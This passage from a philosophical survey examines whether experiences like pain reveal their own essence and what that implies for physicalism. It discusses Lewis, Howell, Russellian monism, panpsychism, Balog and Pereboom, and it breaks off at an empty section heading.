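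Liu borrows an example from Shamik Dasgupta. The fact that people at an event are giving talks, listening to them and asking questions grounds the fact that the event is a conference. A natural explanation is that a conference is essentially an event at which people formally exchange ideas, and that giving talks and asking questions are essentially ways of doing this. Somebody who knew what conferences and these activities are could work out that she was at a conference. Liu imagines a participant who can't work this out. She sees the talks and knows what a conference is, but doesn't know that giving a talk is a way of exchanging ideas.

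If the firing of C-fibres grounds pain in the same way, their essences should explain why. Anyone who knew both essences could then work out that a person whose C-fibres are firing is in pain. If revelation is true, a neurophysiologist with a headache is in a position to know the essence of pain, and she presumably knows from her research what it is for C-fibres to fire. But she cannot deduce that people whose C-fibres are firing are in pain, so either revelation or grounding physicalism seems to be false.

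Unlike Lewis's argument, this one does not assume that a physicalist who accepts revelation must expect headaches to teach people neurophysiology. It allows that a neurophysiologist learns about C-fibres in the usual way, but objects that what she learns about them does not connect with what she learns by being in pain. So a grounding physicalist who escapes Lewis's objection because the essence of pain leaves out its physical basis still has to explain why nobody can deduce the pain from that basis.

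She could question how much neurophysiologists know about the essences of physical properties. If science leaves out part of these essences, the missing part might make the deduction possible. Many physicalists do not want to say this, because they think we already know from physics what kind of thing a physical property is. Physics describes how things are arranged in space and how they change over time according to laws. Opponents such as David Chalmers reply that we can deduce only more facts about structure and change from such a description, and that how a pain feels is not a fact of this kind.

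Alternatively, a grounding physicalist could deny that essences explain grounding. Liu notes that her argument is only about the version on which they do. On another version, it is just necessary, or a law of metaphysics, that certain physical facts ground certain experiences. A physicalist who says this can accept that people know exactly what their pains are and what C-fibres are without knowing anything that connects the two. The difficulty is that a dualist could also say that physical facts ground experiences in this way.

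### Necessity without explanation

In *The Physicalist's Tight Squeeze*, Howell (2015) agrees with Jackson that necessitation is not enough for physicalism. He applies this to necessary connections that nothing explains, which he calls brute necessitation. If certain arrangements of particles brutely necessitated ghosts, nobody would call a theory that included the ghosts physicalist. Howell suggests calling the corresponding view about experience "necessary emergentist dualism".

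This is a problem for Elpidorou, because he defines as physical, in the broad sense, anything that fundamental physical properties necessitate. A dualist who believes that brains *must* produce non-physical feelings could agree that the dullness of a pain is physical in this sense. If the definition is too broad, Elpidorou has not shown that introspection reveals anything a dualist would deny. He could tighten the definition by requiring realisation, but then he would have to deal with functional essences again.

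Howell also doubts that brute necessitation is possible. Suppose God made things so that a property B gives rise to some further property in every possible world. Howell asks whether God could have made them otherwise. If so, B occurs without the further property in some possible worlds, and so does not necessitate it. If not, something about B must prevent even God from separating the two, so the connection is not brute.

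If B is an arrangement of particles and the further property is pain, then B has a basic tendency to give rise to pain. Physicists do not describe any such tendency, and Howell thinks it is already too close to experience for a physicalist to accept as basic. He admits that this depends on what "physical" means, and a physicalist might insist that a tendency counts as physical if it belongs to an arrangement of particles. But that would depart considerably from the idea that physics tells us what particles are like.

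### Howell's subjective physicalism

In an earlier paper, *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism*, Howell (2009) proposed a closer connection between pain and its physical basis. He argues that the world is wholly physical but that no objective theory can describe it completely. A theory is objective, in his sense, only if people can fully understand the states it describes without ever being in them. Physics and neuroscience are objective in this sense. But some physical states are subjective, meaning that nobody can fully grasp them without undergoing them.

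Howell quotes a reply to Jackson's story of Mary in her black-and-white room. In the reply, Mary studies ectoplasm, the non-physical stuff that some dualists might believe explains experience. She learns everything about how ectoplasm works when people see colours, but she still does not know what it is like to see red. Howell infers that her textbooks are inadequate because they describe the world objectively, whether or not the things they describe are physical.

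Being in a state does not always teach people something that they could not have read. Somebody who knows what a salt pill does to the blood learns nothing more about this effect by swallowing one. So there must be something special about states such as seeing red and being in pain. Howell distinguishes two views about what it is:

- *Exclusive* subjective physicalism: qualia are physical properties that even a completed physics would leave out.
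- *Inclusive* subjective physicalism: a completed physics would mention every property, but some of these properties have a side that people can grasp only by having them.

Howell defends the inclusive view. He also distinguishes a narrow sense of "physical" from a broad one, but defines the narrow sense by what it excludes. Something is physical in the narrow sense if it is fundamental, could have failed to exist, and is neither phenomenal nor representational. Something is physical in the broad sense if it supervenes on things that are physical in the narrow sense.

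A dualist will ask whether Mary grasps a new property when she first sees red. If so, physics seems to have left a property out, and if not, she seems to have learned nothing. Howell answers that she grasps a new *aspect* of a property she already knew. He compares this with the atoms of the ancient atomists, which had no parts. An atom that takes up space has a front half and a back half, which seems to contradict its having no parts. The atomists replied that the halves are only conceptual parts. The mind can attend to one half without the other, but nothing could ever separate them. Similarly, according to Howell, people can attend to how a pain feels without thinking of its physical side, but neither could exist without the other.

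Howell attributes the dualist's question to the assumption that two concepts pick out different properties whenever reasoning cannot connect them. He thinks that which properties exist does not depend on how people think, and that one attractive way to count properties is by what they cause. If the felt side and the physical side of a pain never occur without each other, they do not have separate effects. We cannot ask whether the woman would still have winced if her C-fibres had fired without any feeling, because that firing would not have occurred without the feeling.

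This view combines physicalism with a partial form of revelation. A person in pain learns something about the nature of a physical property that she could not have learned from any physical description. Howell therefore gives up the assumption, which Goff attributed to physicalists, that science can reveal the whole nature of a brain state. Without this assumption, physicalists do not need dual revelation. The woman and the neurophysiologist know the same property, but each knows an aspect of it that the other may not. Elpidorou places what introspection reveals at a higher level than the neurons, whereas Howell places it in the physical property itself.

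But the comparison with atoms leaves out what is puzzling about pain. Anyone who knows an atom's size and shape can work out that it has a front half and describe that half in the same terms as the rest, but nobody can work out from a description of C-fibres that their firing has a felt aspect, or what it feels like. A dualist may well think that an aspect of a brain state's nature that physics could never describe is just what she meant by a non-physical property. Howell himself says that the property dualist is perhaps the subjective physicalist's closest friend.

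Howell can insist that aspects are not properties because they are inseparable from the properties they belong to. If he is right, there are not two different things whose necessary connection needs explaining, so his later objection to brute necessitation may not apply. But he also says it is "simply a fact" that there is something it is like to be in certain physical states. Swallowing a salt pill changes the physical state of the blood, and as far as anyone knows this change has no felt aspect. Howell does not explain why the firing of C-fibres should have a felt aspect.

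## Whether experience reveals the inner nature of matter

Howell treats it as a brute fact that some physical states have a felt side. An older idea makes this less surprising by changing the usual picture of matter. Botin (2023), in *Russellian Physicalists get our phenomenal concepts wrong*, traces the idea to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell pointed out that people know about physical things only through their effects on the senses and on instruments, so physics describes things by what they do. Physicists characterise mass, for example, by its tendency to resist acceleration, and do not try to describe what it is in itself.

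Russellian monists hold that all this activity must have intrinsic properties behind it, which things have in themselves and not merely in relation to other things. They think the same intrinsic properties underlie both chairs and experiences. A neurophysiologist can describe in great detail how ions cross the membrane of a C-fibre and how other cells respond, but this describes only what the parts of the brain do. The woman with the headache may know what some of it is in itself, because she feels it. She still makes no discovery in neurophysiology, but she learns something about a physical state that she could never find out from neurophysiology.

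This gives Russellians their own explanation of why nobody can deduce a pain from a description of the brain. They think that the physical concept of C-fibres does not reveal the intrinsic nature of C-fibres, and that anyone who also knew this nature could deduce the pain. A posteriori physicalists think instead that the phenomenal concept of pain does not reveal the physical nature of pain.

Russellian monists disagree about what the intrinsic properties of matter are. Panpsychists believe they are experiences, so that even the basic constituents of matter have some very simple kind of experience. In Sam Coleman's panqualityism, they are qualities like those people experience, but they can exist without anyone experiencing them. Russellian physicalists believe they are purely physical and have no special connection with the mind.

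### Ramseyan humility

Lewis accepted that physics leaves something out, but denied that experience supplies it. His posthumous paper "Ramseyan Humility" (2009) takes its name from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who showed how to state a theory without naming the things it introduces. Suppose that T is the complete and true theory of physics. We can replace "mass", "charge" and the other names for fundamental properties with variables:

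There are properties P₁, P₂, … such that T(P₁, P₂, …).

As in the detective's story about X, Y and Z, we know that something plays each role, but not what. Here, though, no further evidence could tell us, because the complete theory already accounts for everything anyone could observe. If the property that plays the role of mass had swapped places with the one that plays the role of charge, every observation would have been the same. According to Schwarz in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, the core of Lewis's thesis seems to be that our evidence can never rule out possibilities that differ from the actual world only by such swaps.

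The argument assumes that a fundamental property could have played a different role. Someone who thinks that resisting acceleration is part of the nature of mass will deny that anything else could have taken its place.

According to Majeed (2016), Lewis noticed one possible exception in *Ramseyan humility*. It requires assuming both that all the fundamental properties in our world are qualia and that the Identification Thesis is true. Neither assumption would be enough alone. If the property behind mass is a quale but people cannot identify their qualia, they still do not know what that property is. If people can identify their qualia but qualia are not fundamental, they learn nothing about what lies behind mass. Even with both assumptions, we might learn little, since the quale behind mass could be one that no human ever has.

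Lewis rejected the Identification Thesis, so the exception did not help him. On his view, the woman knows the role of pain but not what plays it. A physiologist can tell her that it is the firing of C-fibres, but if she keeps asking what C-fibres are, the answers will eventually refer to fundamental properties that physicists also know only by their roles.

Humility also causes a problem for Lewis's materialism. He saw no reason to deny that there are "idlers", fundamental properties that exist in our world but play no role in any theory. Stoljar points out that Lewis counted a property as physical only if it appears in physics, or in a somewhat improved version of physics. A single idler would then be a non-physical fundamental property, and materialism would be false. This looks more like a fault in the definition than a discovery about the mind, because a property that does nothing in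 the brain gives us no reason to think that pain is non-physical.

### Why nobody notices the parts of a pain

Panpsychists often rely on revelation to argue against physicalism, but it may count against their own view too. Roelofs (2020), in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, defends *constitutive* panpsychism, on which a human experience consists of vastly many tiny experiences, much as a hand consists of particles. But people with headaches do not notice trillions of tiny experiences. A panpsychist cannot simply reply that experiences sometimes differ from how they seem, because a physicalist could say the same.

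One form of the objection runs as follows:

1. If constitutive panpsychism is true, a vast array of tiny experiences makes up each human experience.
2. Reflecting on a human experience does not reveal any such array.
3. Reflecting on an experience reveals its whole nature.
4. Whatever makes up a thing is part of its nature.
5. So constitutive panpsychism is false.

Roelofs keeps the third claim and rejects the fourth. Someone who knows exactly what a square is but has no idea what a triangle is could not work out that every square divides into four right-angled triangles, even though no part of the nature of squares is hidden from her. Roelofs concludes that knowing the nature of a property enables people to work out the necessary truths about it only when those truths involve no other property whose nature they do not know. We do not know what an electron's experiences are like, if it has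 any, so we cannot expect to work out that such experiences make up a headache.

But if the tiny experiences are parts of the woman's headache, she seems to be having them, so she ought to be able to find out what they are like. Roelofs answers that finding this out takes more than having the experience. A ferret, for example, has experiences but cannot form concepts of them. A person must also be able to attend to the experience, and Roelofs thinks nobody can attend to a single tiny experience.

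Roelofs calls two experiences *confused* if a person cannot attend to one without also attending to the other, and so cannot distinguish them in this way. The term comes from Leibniz, who said that the sounds of all the bits of water striking the shore are confused in the roar of the sea. Roelofs also imagines a coffee drinker with an untrained palate who has all the taste experiences of a connoisseur, but has them as a single blended flavour and cannot pick out the bitterness. According to Roelofs, tiny experiences blend in this way because of how the brain handles information. The rest of the brain may be sensitive to whether a neuron fires but, as far as anyone knows, not to what individual ions do inside it. Each tiny experience therefore makes a minute difference to how a headache feels without standing out from the others.

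The coffee drinker can discover her confusion by training her palate. In other cases people might have to experience one of the ingredients alone. Roelofs's example is pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people feel pain but do not find it unpleasant. Perhaps only somebody who had recovered from it could distinguish the sensation in an ordinary pain from its unpleasantness. If people never experience an ingredient alone, introspection may give them no sign that it is there.

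Some philosophers object that experiences positively seem smooth. An expanse of red, for example, does not look like the activity of billions of separate particles. Roelofs replies that experiences seem smooth only because people fail to notice any parts and conclude that there are none. This kind of impression can change on reflection, as when a speech that at first seemed beautiful comes to seem merely saccharine. A straight stick in water, by contrast, goes on looking bent however much one thinks about it. D. M. Armstrong compared a similar mistake to the stage illusion of the headless woman, in which the audience does not see the woman's head and has the vivid impression that she has none.

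These replies are reasonable, but they imply that ordinary introspection cannot support constitutive panpsychism. People will find no tiny experiences when they introspect, whether the theory is true or false.

Roelofs has more trouble with the variety of human experiences. Physics describes only a few kinds of fundamental property, so many panpsychists would like to build all human experiences from a few basic qualities. Any two experiences would then presumably have something in common, but Goff thinks the experiences of red and mint have nothing in common. Roelofs cannot reply here that we do not know the natures involved, because people experience both.

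Coleman suggests that one could pass from tastes to sounds and from sounds to colours by tiny steps, as one can pass from one colour to another. He points out that what people call taste is already partly smell. Adams doubted that there is such a scale across the senses. Roelofs considers Coleman's suggestion bold and open to doubt, and admits that this may be where revelation threatens panpsychists most. Panpsychists could instead accept many basic qualities, as Lewtas does, but their theory would then lose much of its simplicity.

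### Whether physicalists can borrow this reply

A physicalist could say that a headache consists of many neural events that people can attend to only as a group. This would explain why introspection does not reveal neurons. It would also answer the argument that qualia must be simple because they seem simple, and Adams's claim, against Leibniz, that people can taste that sweetness has no hidden structure.

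But the ingredients in Roelofs's examples already have a felt quality, so it is not hard to understand how bitterness and aroma could blend into the flavour of coffee. It is much harder to understand how events with no felt quality could blend into a pain, and calling the blend confused does not explain how they could.

An ordinary physicalist, who thinks science can tell us what neural events are, cannot use the example of the square and the triangle either. A neurophysiologist with a headache would then know the nature of the pain and the natures of its ingredients. By Roelofs's principle, she should be able to work out that the ingredients make up the pain, but a posteriori physicalists believe she could not. So Roelofs's version of revelation still counts against ordinary physicalism, as it was meant to.

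A physicalist could make revelation harmless to her view by denying that science reveals the natures of neural events. Roelofs accepts this, but points out that she would no longer be an ordinary physicalist. Stoljar distinguishes two conceptions of the physical. On the first, a property is physical if physical theory describes it, or if it follows a priori from properties that physical theory describes. On the second, a property is physical if it belongs to a full account of what ordinary physical objects are in themselves. A panpsychist could accept that experiences are physical in this wider sense, because she thinks they are what physical objects are in themselves.

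### Whether revelation makes pain causally idle

People who attend to their pain do not find neurons, and they may not find any causal powers either. Goff (2018), in *Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View*, thinks that this threatens believers in revelation with epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no effects. He sets out the argument as follows, where a disposition is a tendency to produce certain effects:

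1. If revelation is true and conscious states have some dispositions essentially, then introspection reveals that they do.
2. Revelation is true.
3. Introspection does not reveal that conscious states have any dispositions essentially.
4. So conscious states have no dispositions essentially.
5. If conscious states have no dispositions essentially, epiphenomenalism is true.
6. So epiphenomenalism is true.

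Many philosophers will reject the fifth claim. Humeans think causation depends ultimately on how things are arranged across space and time, and others think it depends on laws of nature that exist in addition to the things they govern. On either view, pain can cause people to wince even if nothing in its essence guarantees that it will. The argument is therefore a problem mainly for people, such as Goff, who accept revelation and also think that a thing's dispositions come from its essential nature.

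Hedda Hassel Mørch, who also holds both views, rejects the third claim. She thinks anyone who reflects on pain can see that it makes people try to avoid it. They may fail, or endure the pain for some other reason, but it is hard to conceive of pain itself making people pursue it. If she is right, introspection reveals a causal power.

Goff finds it conceivable that some odd creatures are drawn to what hurts them. Mørch concedes that this seems conceivable if we assume that laws or patterns determine what pain causes. She claims only that *if* pain causes something because of its intrinsic character, it causes attempts to avoid the pain. But a pain that causes nothing is consistent with this claim, so she still has to explain why pain has any effects.

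One explanation Mørch offers is that an ideal reasoner could not conceive of pain without effects, although ordinary people can. Goff replies that a physicalist could equally say that an ideal reasoner would recognise pain as physical. Mørch answers that people may reason ideally about the aspects of pain that rule out its being physical but not about those that give it causal power. Her answer is consistent, but Goff reasonably asks why the two cases differ, since neither seems to involve difficult reasoning.

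Her other explanation is that pain has non-phenomenal features that activate its power. Goff prefers a similar view, on which pain is one aspect of a larger property, *pain+*, which also has aspects that people do not feel. Pain alone has no essential connection with avoidance, but pain+ does. Goff insists that the feeling contributes to avoidance as part of pain+. He uses Roelofs's qualification to explain why people do not notice this. Pain's contribution depends on other aspects whose nature they do not know, so revelation does not require them to know about that contribution.

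Goff still has to explain why a creature drawn to its own pain seems absurd. He suggests that such a creature would be deeply irrational, since pain is a *reason* to avoid what hurts, and that people mistake this irrationality for a causal impossibility. He compares a creature whose pain and pleasure have swapped causal roles with one whose experiences of two colours have swapped roles. The colour swap does not seem absurd, although colour experiences presumably have just as much causal power. This supports Goff's explanation, but Mørch could reply that people can detect some causal powers by introspection and not others.

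Goff admits that his view is not entirely satisfying because nobody has a positive idea of the hidden aspects of pain+. The view also brings him closer to physicalists who say introspection reveals only one side of a brain state. He would answer that revelation applies fully to the side people feel, which on his view is not physical.

### A harder problem for Russellian physicalists

Russellian physicalists try to keep the advantages of Russell's idea without treating experience, or anything like it, as fundamental. Botin argues that revelation is a bigger problem for them than for ordinary a posteriori physicalists.

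A posteriori physicalists can answer Goff that the phenomenal concept of pain reveals part of the essence of pain, though not in physical terms. Russellian physicalists cannot give this answer, because they believe a complete account of matter, including its intrinsic properties, would let someone deduce the pain. Botin thinks such a deduction is possible only if the concepts in that account and the concept of pain present their objects in a similar way.

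This leads to a dilemma about the intrinsic properties. If they are recognisably physical, they are unlike anything people find in introspection, so the phenomenal concept of pain reveals nothing about what pain is. Russellians adopted their theory largely because they could not believe this conclusion. But if the intrinsic properties are like what people find in introspection, something very like experience is fundamental, and most philosophers would not call the theory physicalism.

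A reader of Botin's paper objected that the 0s and 1s in a computer look nothing like the icons on its screen, yet one can deduce facts about the icons from the digits. Botin replies that anybody who knows what an icon is knows that it is a pattern of light, and that a string of digits is also a pattern. If people thought of icons as having no structure, they could not make the deduction.

C. D. Brown tries to find common ground by pointing out that people take their experiences to have an intrinsic character that they can know only from the inside and that science cannot analyse. None of this is distinctively mental, so purely physical intrinsic properties might explain it. Botin answers that this explanation leaves out the redness of an experience of red, which still does not seem physical. Derk Pereboom, another Russellian, denies that experiences have the qualities that introspection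 attributes to them, but this gives up revelation about the features that distinguish one experience from another.

Russellian physicalists could also give up the claim that anyone could deduce pain from a complete account of matter. They would then need to appeal to phenomenal concepts, as a posteriori physicalists do, to explain why the deduction fails. Botin thinks the hidden intrinsic properties would no longer explain anything.

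The dilemma depends on the assumption that no description in non-qualitative terms could entail anything about how an experience feels. Botin admits this is partly an intuition, though philosophers on both sides share it. A Russellian could reply that nobody can judge what the intrinsic properties entail, because nobody has any concept of them. The comparison with a posteriori physicalism depends on whether people can know the same nature in two unconnected ways. Botin thinks Díaz León, Elpidorou and Trogdon have answered Goff's doubts about this. If they have not, revelation is as much of a problem for a posteriori physicalists as for Russellians.

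Botin raises another objection that applies to panpsychists too. If only the effects of matter can register on a physical system, it is hard to see how introspection could detect matter's intrinsic nature. Brown replies that people do not need to detect the intrinsic nature of their brain states, because they are directly acquainted with it simply by being in those states. But Keith Frankish asks how merely being something could be enough to make one aware of it.

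Lewis's swaps make the difficulty more vivid. Suppose that the intrinsic properties behind the woman's C-fibres had been different but had played exactly the same roles. The same signals would have passed through her brain, and she would have said just as confidently that she knew what her pain was. A Russellian can insist that she would have felt something different and meant something different by her words. But the difference would not have affected anything she said or did, so it is doubtful whether her confidence is evidence that she knows the inner nature of her brain.

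### Thoughts in the mind of God

Stoljar argued that anyone who accepts the argument from revelation has to treat experiences as primitive. He used the example of a spiritualist, who identifies experiences with thoughts in the mind of God. If he is right, constitutive panpsychists cannot accept the argument from revelation, since they think experiences consist of simpler experiences.

Roelofs's example of the square suggests that Stoljar's conclusion is too strong. Stoljar's argument does count against a spiritualist who says that being in pain just is being a certain thought in God's mind. If that were true, a person who knows the whole nature of pain would also know the whole nature of that thought, and should be able to tell that they are the same unless there are two unconnected ways to know it. But a more cautious spiritualist could say that God's thoughts *make up* human pains. An atheist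 in pain could then know exactly what pain is without being able to work out what it consists of, because she would not know the natures of God's thoughts.

The same goes for Stoljar's other example, the theory that experiences are arrangements of pumpkins. If Russell was right, nobody knows what pumpkins are in themselves, so revelation alone cannot rule out that their inner nature makes up our pains. The best evidence against the theory is that altering or destroying pumpkins does not stop people from having headaches.

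## Whether introspection misrepresents experience

Many physicalists would sooner reject revelation than change their idea of matter to make room for it. They then have to explain why it seems true to so many people, physicalists included. Liu divides revelation into two claims. Let "X" stand for a description of how pain feels, even if nobody can put it into words:

1. A person in pain is in a position to know that painfulness is X.
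2. "X" captures the essence of painfulness.

A physicalist can accept that people know how pain feels but deny that this knowledge tells them what pain essentially is. A more radical option is to deny that pain has the felt character it seems to have.

### A sense of insight

Brian McLaughlin rejects only the claim about essence. In a 2001 passage that Liu quotes, he writes that phenomenal concepts "simply name or demonstrate" phenomenal properties and reveal nothing about their essential nature. On this view, the woman with the headache is like someone who points at a closed box, picking out the right thing without learning what is inside.

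David Papineau adds that any normal way of getting information is fallible and reveals only part of the nature of its objects. If introspection were an exception, it would be hard to explain as a natural faculty. Liu replies that this argument will not trouble people who already think experiences are non-physical. Liu is right, but the argument still gives physicalists a reason to doubt revelation.

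None of this explains why revelation *seems* true. In *Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog (2012) tries to explain this by describing how people think about their experiences. On her view, a phenomenal concept contains the experience it refers to, as a quotation contains the quoted word, and people form it by a mental operation that probably involves attention. Anyone who understands quotation marks accepts without evidence that a quoted word refers to itself. Similarly, someone who forms a phenomenal concept of her experience accepts that it refers to that experience. Whether she is thinking of scarlet or of red in general depends on which other experiences she would judge to be of the same kind.

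When someone looks at an apple, the apple is not part of her perception, so illusion is possible. But when she attends to her pain, the pain is part of her thought, so thinking about the pain feels the same as having it. According to Balog, this is why people feel they have direct insight into the nature of pain. Balog accepts that this is a kind of insight, but says it reveals nothing about the metaphysical nature of pain. A person has this insight simply by being in pain, whereas a scientist gains insight into a brain state by analysing it into its components. People expect the first kind of insight to lead to the second, and when it doesn't, they conclude that science has left something out.

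Byrne describes a related diagnosis by Papineau, on which a scientific description of pain seems to leave out the pain because thinking about C-fibres does not hurt. This reasoning is fallacious because a thought can refer to a pain without containing one.

Balog's view leaves ordinary self-knowledge mostly intact. People can still be certain that they feel like *this*, much as nobody can be wrong in judging that she is thinking about life on another planet. The woman loses only the knowledge of what her pain essentially is, which Lewis already denied she had.

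However, quotation does not obviously explain the sense of insight. Someone who knows no Hungarian can quote a Hungarian word without feeling that she understands it. Balog would presumably answer that a quoted experience is different because the thinker feels it. But then the feeling explains most of the sense of insight, and a dualist can say that the feeling produces this sense because it really does reveal its own nature. Balog admits that dualists could accept her account of phenomenal concepts. She argues that they would gain nothing by adding that experiences are non-physical, since the concepts already explain why people cannot see how a brain state could be a pain.

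### Appearance and reality

A common objection to views like McLaughlin's and Balog's is that pain cannot have a hidden nature, because there is no gap between appearance and reality for experiences. Liu shows that philosophers have meant several things by saying there is no such gap.

Some philosophers hold that an experience is painful if and only if it appears painful to the person who has it. "Appears" can express a belief, as when it appears to somebody that the economy is slowing down. It can also describe an experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear unequal even to people who have measured them.

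If "appears" expresses a belief, the claim is that people always notice their experiences and never misjudge them. This is doubtful, because a busy woman may not notice that she is anxious, and a man who thinks of himself as calm may deny that he is angry. Liu finds it plausible to make the weaker claim that people normally know what they are feeling if they are attentive and their expectations about themselves do not mislead them.

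If "appears" describes an experience, the claim may only mean that an experience is painful if and only if the person feels pain. That is hard to deny but not very informative. The claim is controversial if it means that the person has a second experience directed at the pain, as seeing an apple is directed at the apple.

All these versions concern *which* phenomenal properties an experience has. The one tied to revelation concerns the essences of those properties. Liu formulates it roughly as follows, where Q is a phenomenal property:

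X is the whole essence of Q if and only if anyone who has an experience with Q experiences that essence as X and nothing else.

She attributes this idea to Thomas Nagel, who doubted that it makes sense to ask what his experiences are "really like, as opposed to how they appear to me".

Liu derives this version from revelation using two principles. The first is that if "X" captures the essence of Q, then X is all there is to that essence. The second is that if having the experience puts someone in a position to know this essence, then she experiences it as X and only as X. But experiencing an essence does not guarantee knowing it. Somebody could experience the essence of pain without forming any view about it, or while suspecting that pain has a further, hidden nature.

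So the slogan is less of a threat to physicalism than it sounds. A physicalist can agree that whatever feels exactly like pain is pain, and that attentive people rarely misjudge their pains. She only has to reject the version about essences. But Liu suspects that people tacitly rely on this version when they find it obvious, as Kripke did, that pain could exist without C-fibres. It is unclear why they would find this obvious if they thought pain might have a hidden essence. A physicalist who explains Kripke's intuition this way still has to say how the essence of pain can differ from how pain appears.

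### Pereboom's hypothesis

In *Consciousness and the Prospects of Physicalism* (2011), Derk Pereboom develops the qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis, according to which introspection represents phenomenal properties as having qualitative natures that they may not have. He claims only that this inaccuracy is an open possibility.

Pereboom compares introspection with colour vision. On some theories, the redness of a tomato is a disposition of its surface to reflect light, although people see it as a simple quality. Ball explains in *Critical Notice* that Pereboom thinks introspection may similarly represent phenomenal properties as *primitive*. A primitive property does not consist of anything more fundamental, and experience reveals its entire qualitative nature. If introspection represents pain this way, it is not surprising that people believe in revelation.

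Pereboom accepts that people introspectively represent phenomenal properties as having natures found in no physical theory. He questions whether these representations are accurate, which he thinks the main arguments against physicalism need to assume. When Mary leaves her black-and-white room and sees something red, she forms a belief about what seeing red is like. As Ball explains, Pereboom thinks this belief has two contents. One is that her experience has a certain primitive quality, which is new to her but false. The other is that it has whatever feature normally causes people to represent their experiences this way, which is true, but she already knew it. So she does not learn any truth that physicalism leaves out.

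Pereboom treats zombies the same way. We can conceive of creatures that are physically identical to us and lack the qualities introspection attributes to our experiences. But if our experiences lack those qualities too, the creatures may be no different from us.

In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto (2024) classifies Pereboom as a weak illusionist. Weak illusionists believe that experiences have phenomenal properties that only seem incompatible with physicalism, while strong illusionists deny that experiences have phenomenal properties. Liu points out that the difference may be partly verbal in Pereboom's case, since Pereboom says that the what-it's-like features of experiences would not exist if his hypothesis were true.

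### How wrong people could be

Pereboom supports his hypothesis with two stories about mistaken introspection. In one, members of a fraternity show a new student a razor, blindfold him and tell him they will draw it across his throat, but they use an icicle instead. For a split second he believes he is in pain, and then he realises that he felt only cold. In the other, a dentist hid the needle from Pereboom's daughter before an injection and told her he would drop bits of cold water into her mouth. She said afterwards that she had not much liked the drops, but they had not hurt.

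Adams (2013), in *Consciousness, Physicalism, and Panpsychism*, his review of the book, is not convinced, because the student may have been wrong only about what was touching him and may have recoiled more than usual from something cold. Adams is also wary of drawing metaphysical conclusions from such cases, because people tend to adjust their judgements to what they think others believe. Besides, mistaking cold for pain is a far smaller error than Pereboom needs, since the student was at least right that he felt something.

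Adams thinks that a pain *presents itself*, which means that the feeling and the awareness of it are the same thing. On this view, the awareness does not represent anything, so it cannot misrepresent anything. People make mistakes only when they apply concepts to the feeling, as the student did when he classified it as pain.

This proposal also counts against dualists. If the awareness of a pain represents nothing, it does not represent the pain as non-physical. So Adams also rejects the premise that Pereboom shares with his opponents, and he has come to doubt that their arguments prove as much as people have claimed. He still thinks that Tiffany, an imaginary authority on the physiology of pain, would learn something the first time she felt intense pain. But he leaves open whether she would learn about a further property or gain an insight into one that physics also describes. He also does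 not think this would be knowledge of a truth. Lewis's argument is about knowledge *that* a quale has a certain essence, so a physicalist could accept that Tiffany gains the kind of knowledge Adams describes.

Ball argues that Pereboom's hypothesis requires people to be wrong about every phenomenal feature of their experiences. There is nothing it is like to be a zombie, so zombies lack all phenomenal properties, not just *primitive* ones. To explain away their conceivability, Pereboom has to say that human beings may also lack every phenomenal feature that introspection attributes to them. If a headache seems throbbing, unpleasant and located behind the left eye, introspection would have to be wrong about all of this, and even about there being something it is like to have the headache.

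Pereboom can reply that "I am in pain" might still be true. People expect water to be a single kind of stuff, but they would still call it water if the lakes turned out to contain a mixture. Similarly, "pain" might refer to whatever physical state normally causes people to represent themselves as being in pain, even if that state is not as they represent it. Ball accepts this for small errors. If pain seemed simple and turned out to be complex, it would still be pain. But a state that is not at all unpleasant, and that there is nothing it is like to be in, is not a pain. The hypothesis would then leave open the possibility that nobody has ever been in pain, which Ball thinks our evidence rules out.

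Pereboom could retreat to the claim that introspection is wrong only in representing pain as primitive. The woman's headache would then really throb and be unpleasant, but she would be wrong to suppose that nothing about its nature was hidden from her. This would be enough to reject revelation and would leave her ordinary self-knowledge almost intact. But it would no longer explain away zombies, and it would bring Pereboom's view close to those of Balog and McLaughlin.

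### Liu's test

Pereboom's hypothesis seems well suited to explaining the intuition of revelation. Liu tests this by comparing the hypothesis with an explanation that a believer in revelation can give. If pain manifests its essence to people who feel it, they will naturally judge that painfulness is X. Since they experience it only as X, they will also judge that "X" captures its essence. A physicalist has to explain the same judgements without assuming that both are true. Her explanation depends on whether an introspective representation is a belief or an experience.

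Suppose first that it is a belief. The woman's brain state has no felt character, but she falsely believes that it does. Liu objects that feeling a pain and believing that one feels it seem different from the inside, yet this version implies that people cannot tell them apart. It is also unclear why the woman has the belief. No misleading appearance caused it, because on this version the pain does not appear to her in any way apart from the belief. Carelessness does not explain it either, since attending more closely would not show her the hidden physical nature of her state. And she could not have expected her pain to be X unless she already had the concept of X, which people normally get by having experiences that are X.

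Shabasson (2021) proposes that people are subject to the illusion of phenomenal consciousness because they are disposed to draw mistaken inferences when they introspect. The theory appeals to the opacity of introspection and to people's intuition that their judgements about their own states are infallible. It also assumes that anyone who makes a judgement must believe, at least tacitly, that she is justified in making it. This could explain why people are so confident in a false belief about their experiences, though Liu would still ask how they acquired the concept of X.

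Pereboom prefers to treat introspective representations as experiences. On this version, the woman has a second experience that misrepresents her headache as being X. But there also seems to be something it is like to have the second experience. According to the hypothesis, that must be an illusion too, so Pereboom allows for a third experience that misrepresents the second. To avoid an infinite regress, he says that at some level a person merely *believes* that she is representing a mental state.

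Liu replies that if there is nothing it is like to have any of these experiences, it is hard to see how they could together create the illusion of a felt pain. If the belief at the top is supposed to create it, the problems with the first version return. Pereboom concedes that his proposal "resists imaginative conception".

Liu concludes that if physicalists have no satisfactory explanation of the intuition, the best explanation is plausibly that revelation is true. But her objections apply to people who deny that painfulness is X. Physicalists who accept that painfulness is X, and deny only that "X" captures its essence, can use half of her explanation, which is that people take "X" to capture the essence because they do not experience painfulness as anything else. People would make the same judgement if part of the essence were hidden from them, just as Armstrong's audience sees no head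 on the woman on the stage and concludes that she has none. Liu thinks there is more reason to believe that the essence is revealed than that it is hidden, and she may be right, but the intuition alone does not show this.

### Whether phenomenal concepts are dualist concepts

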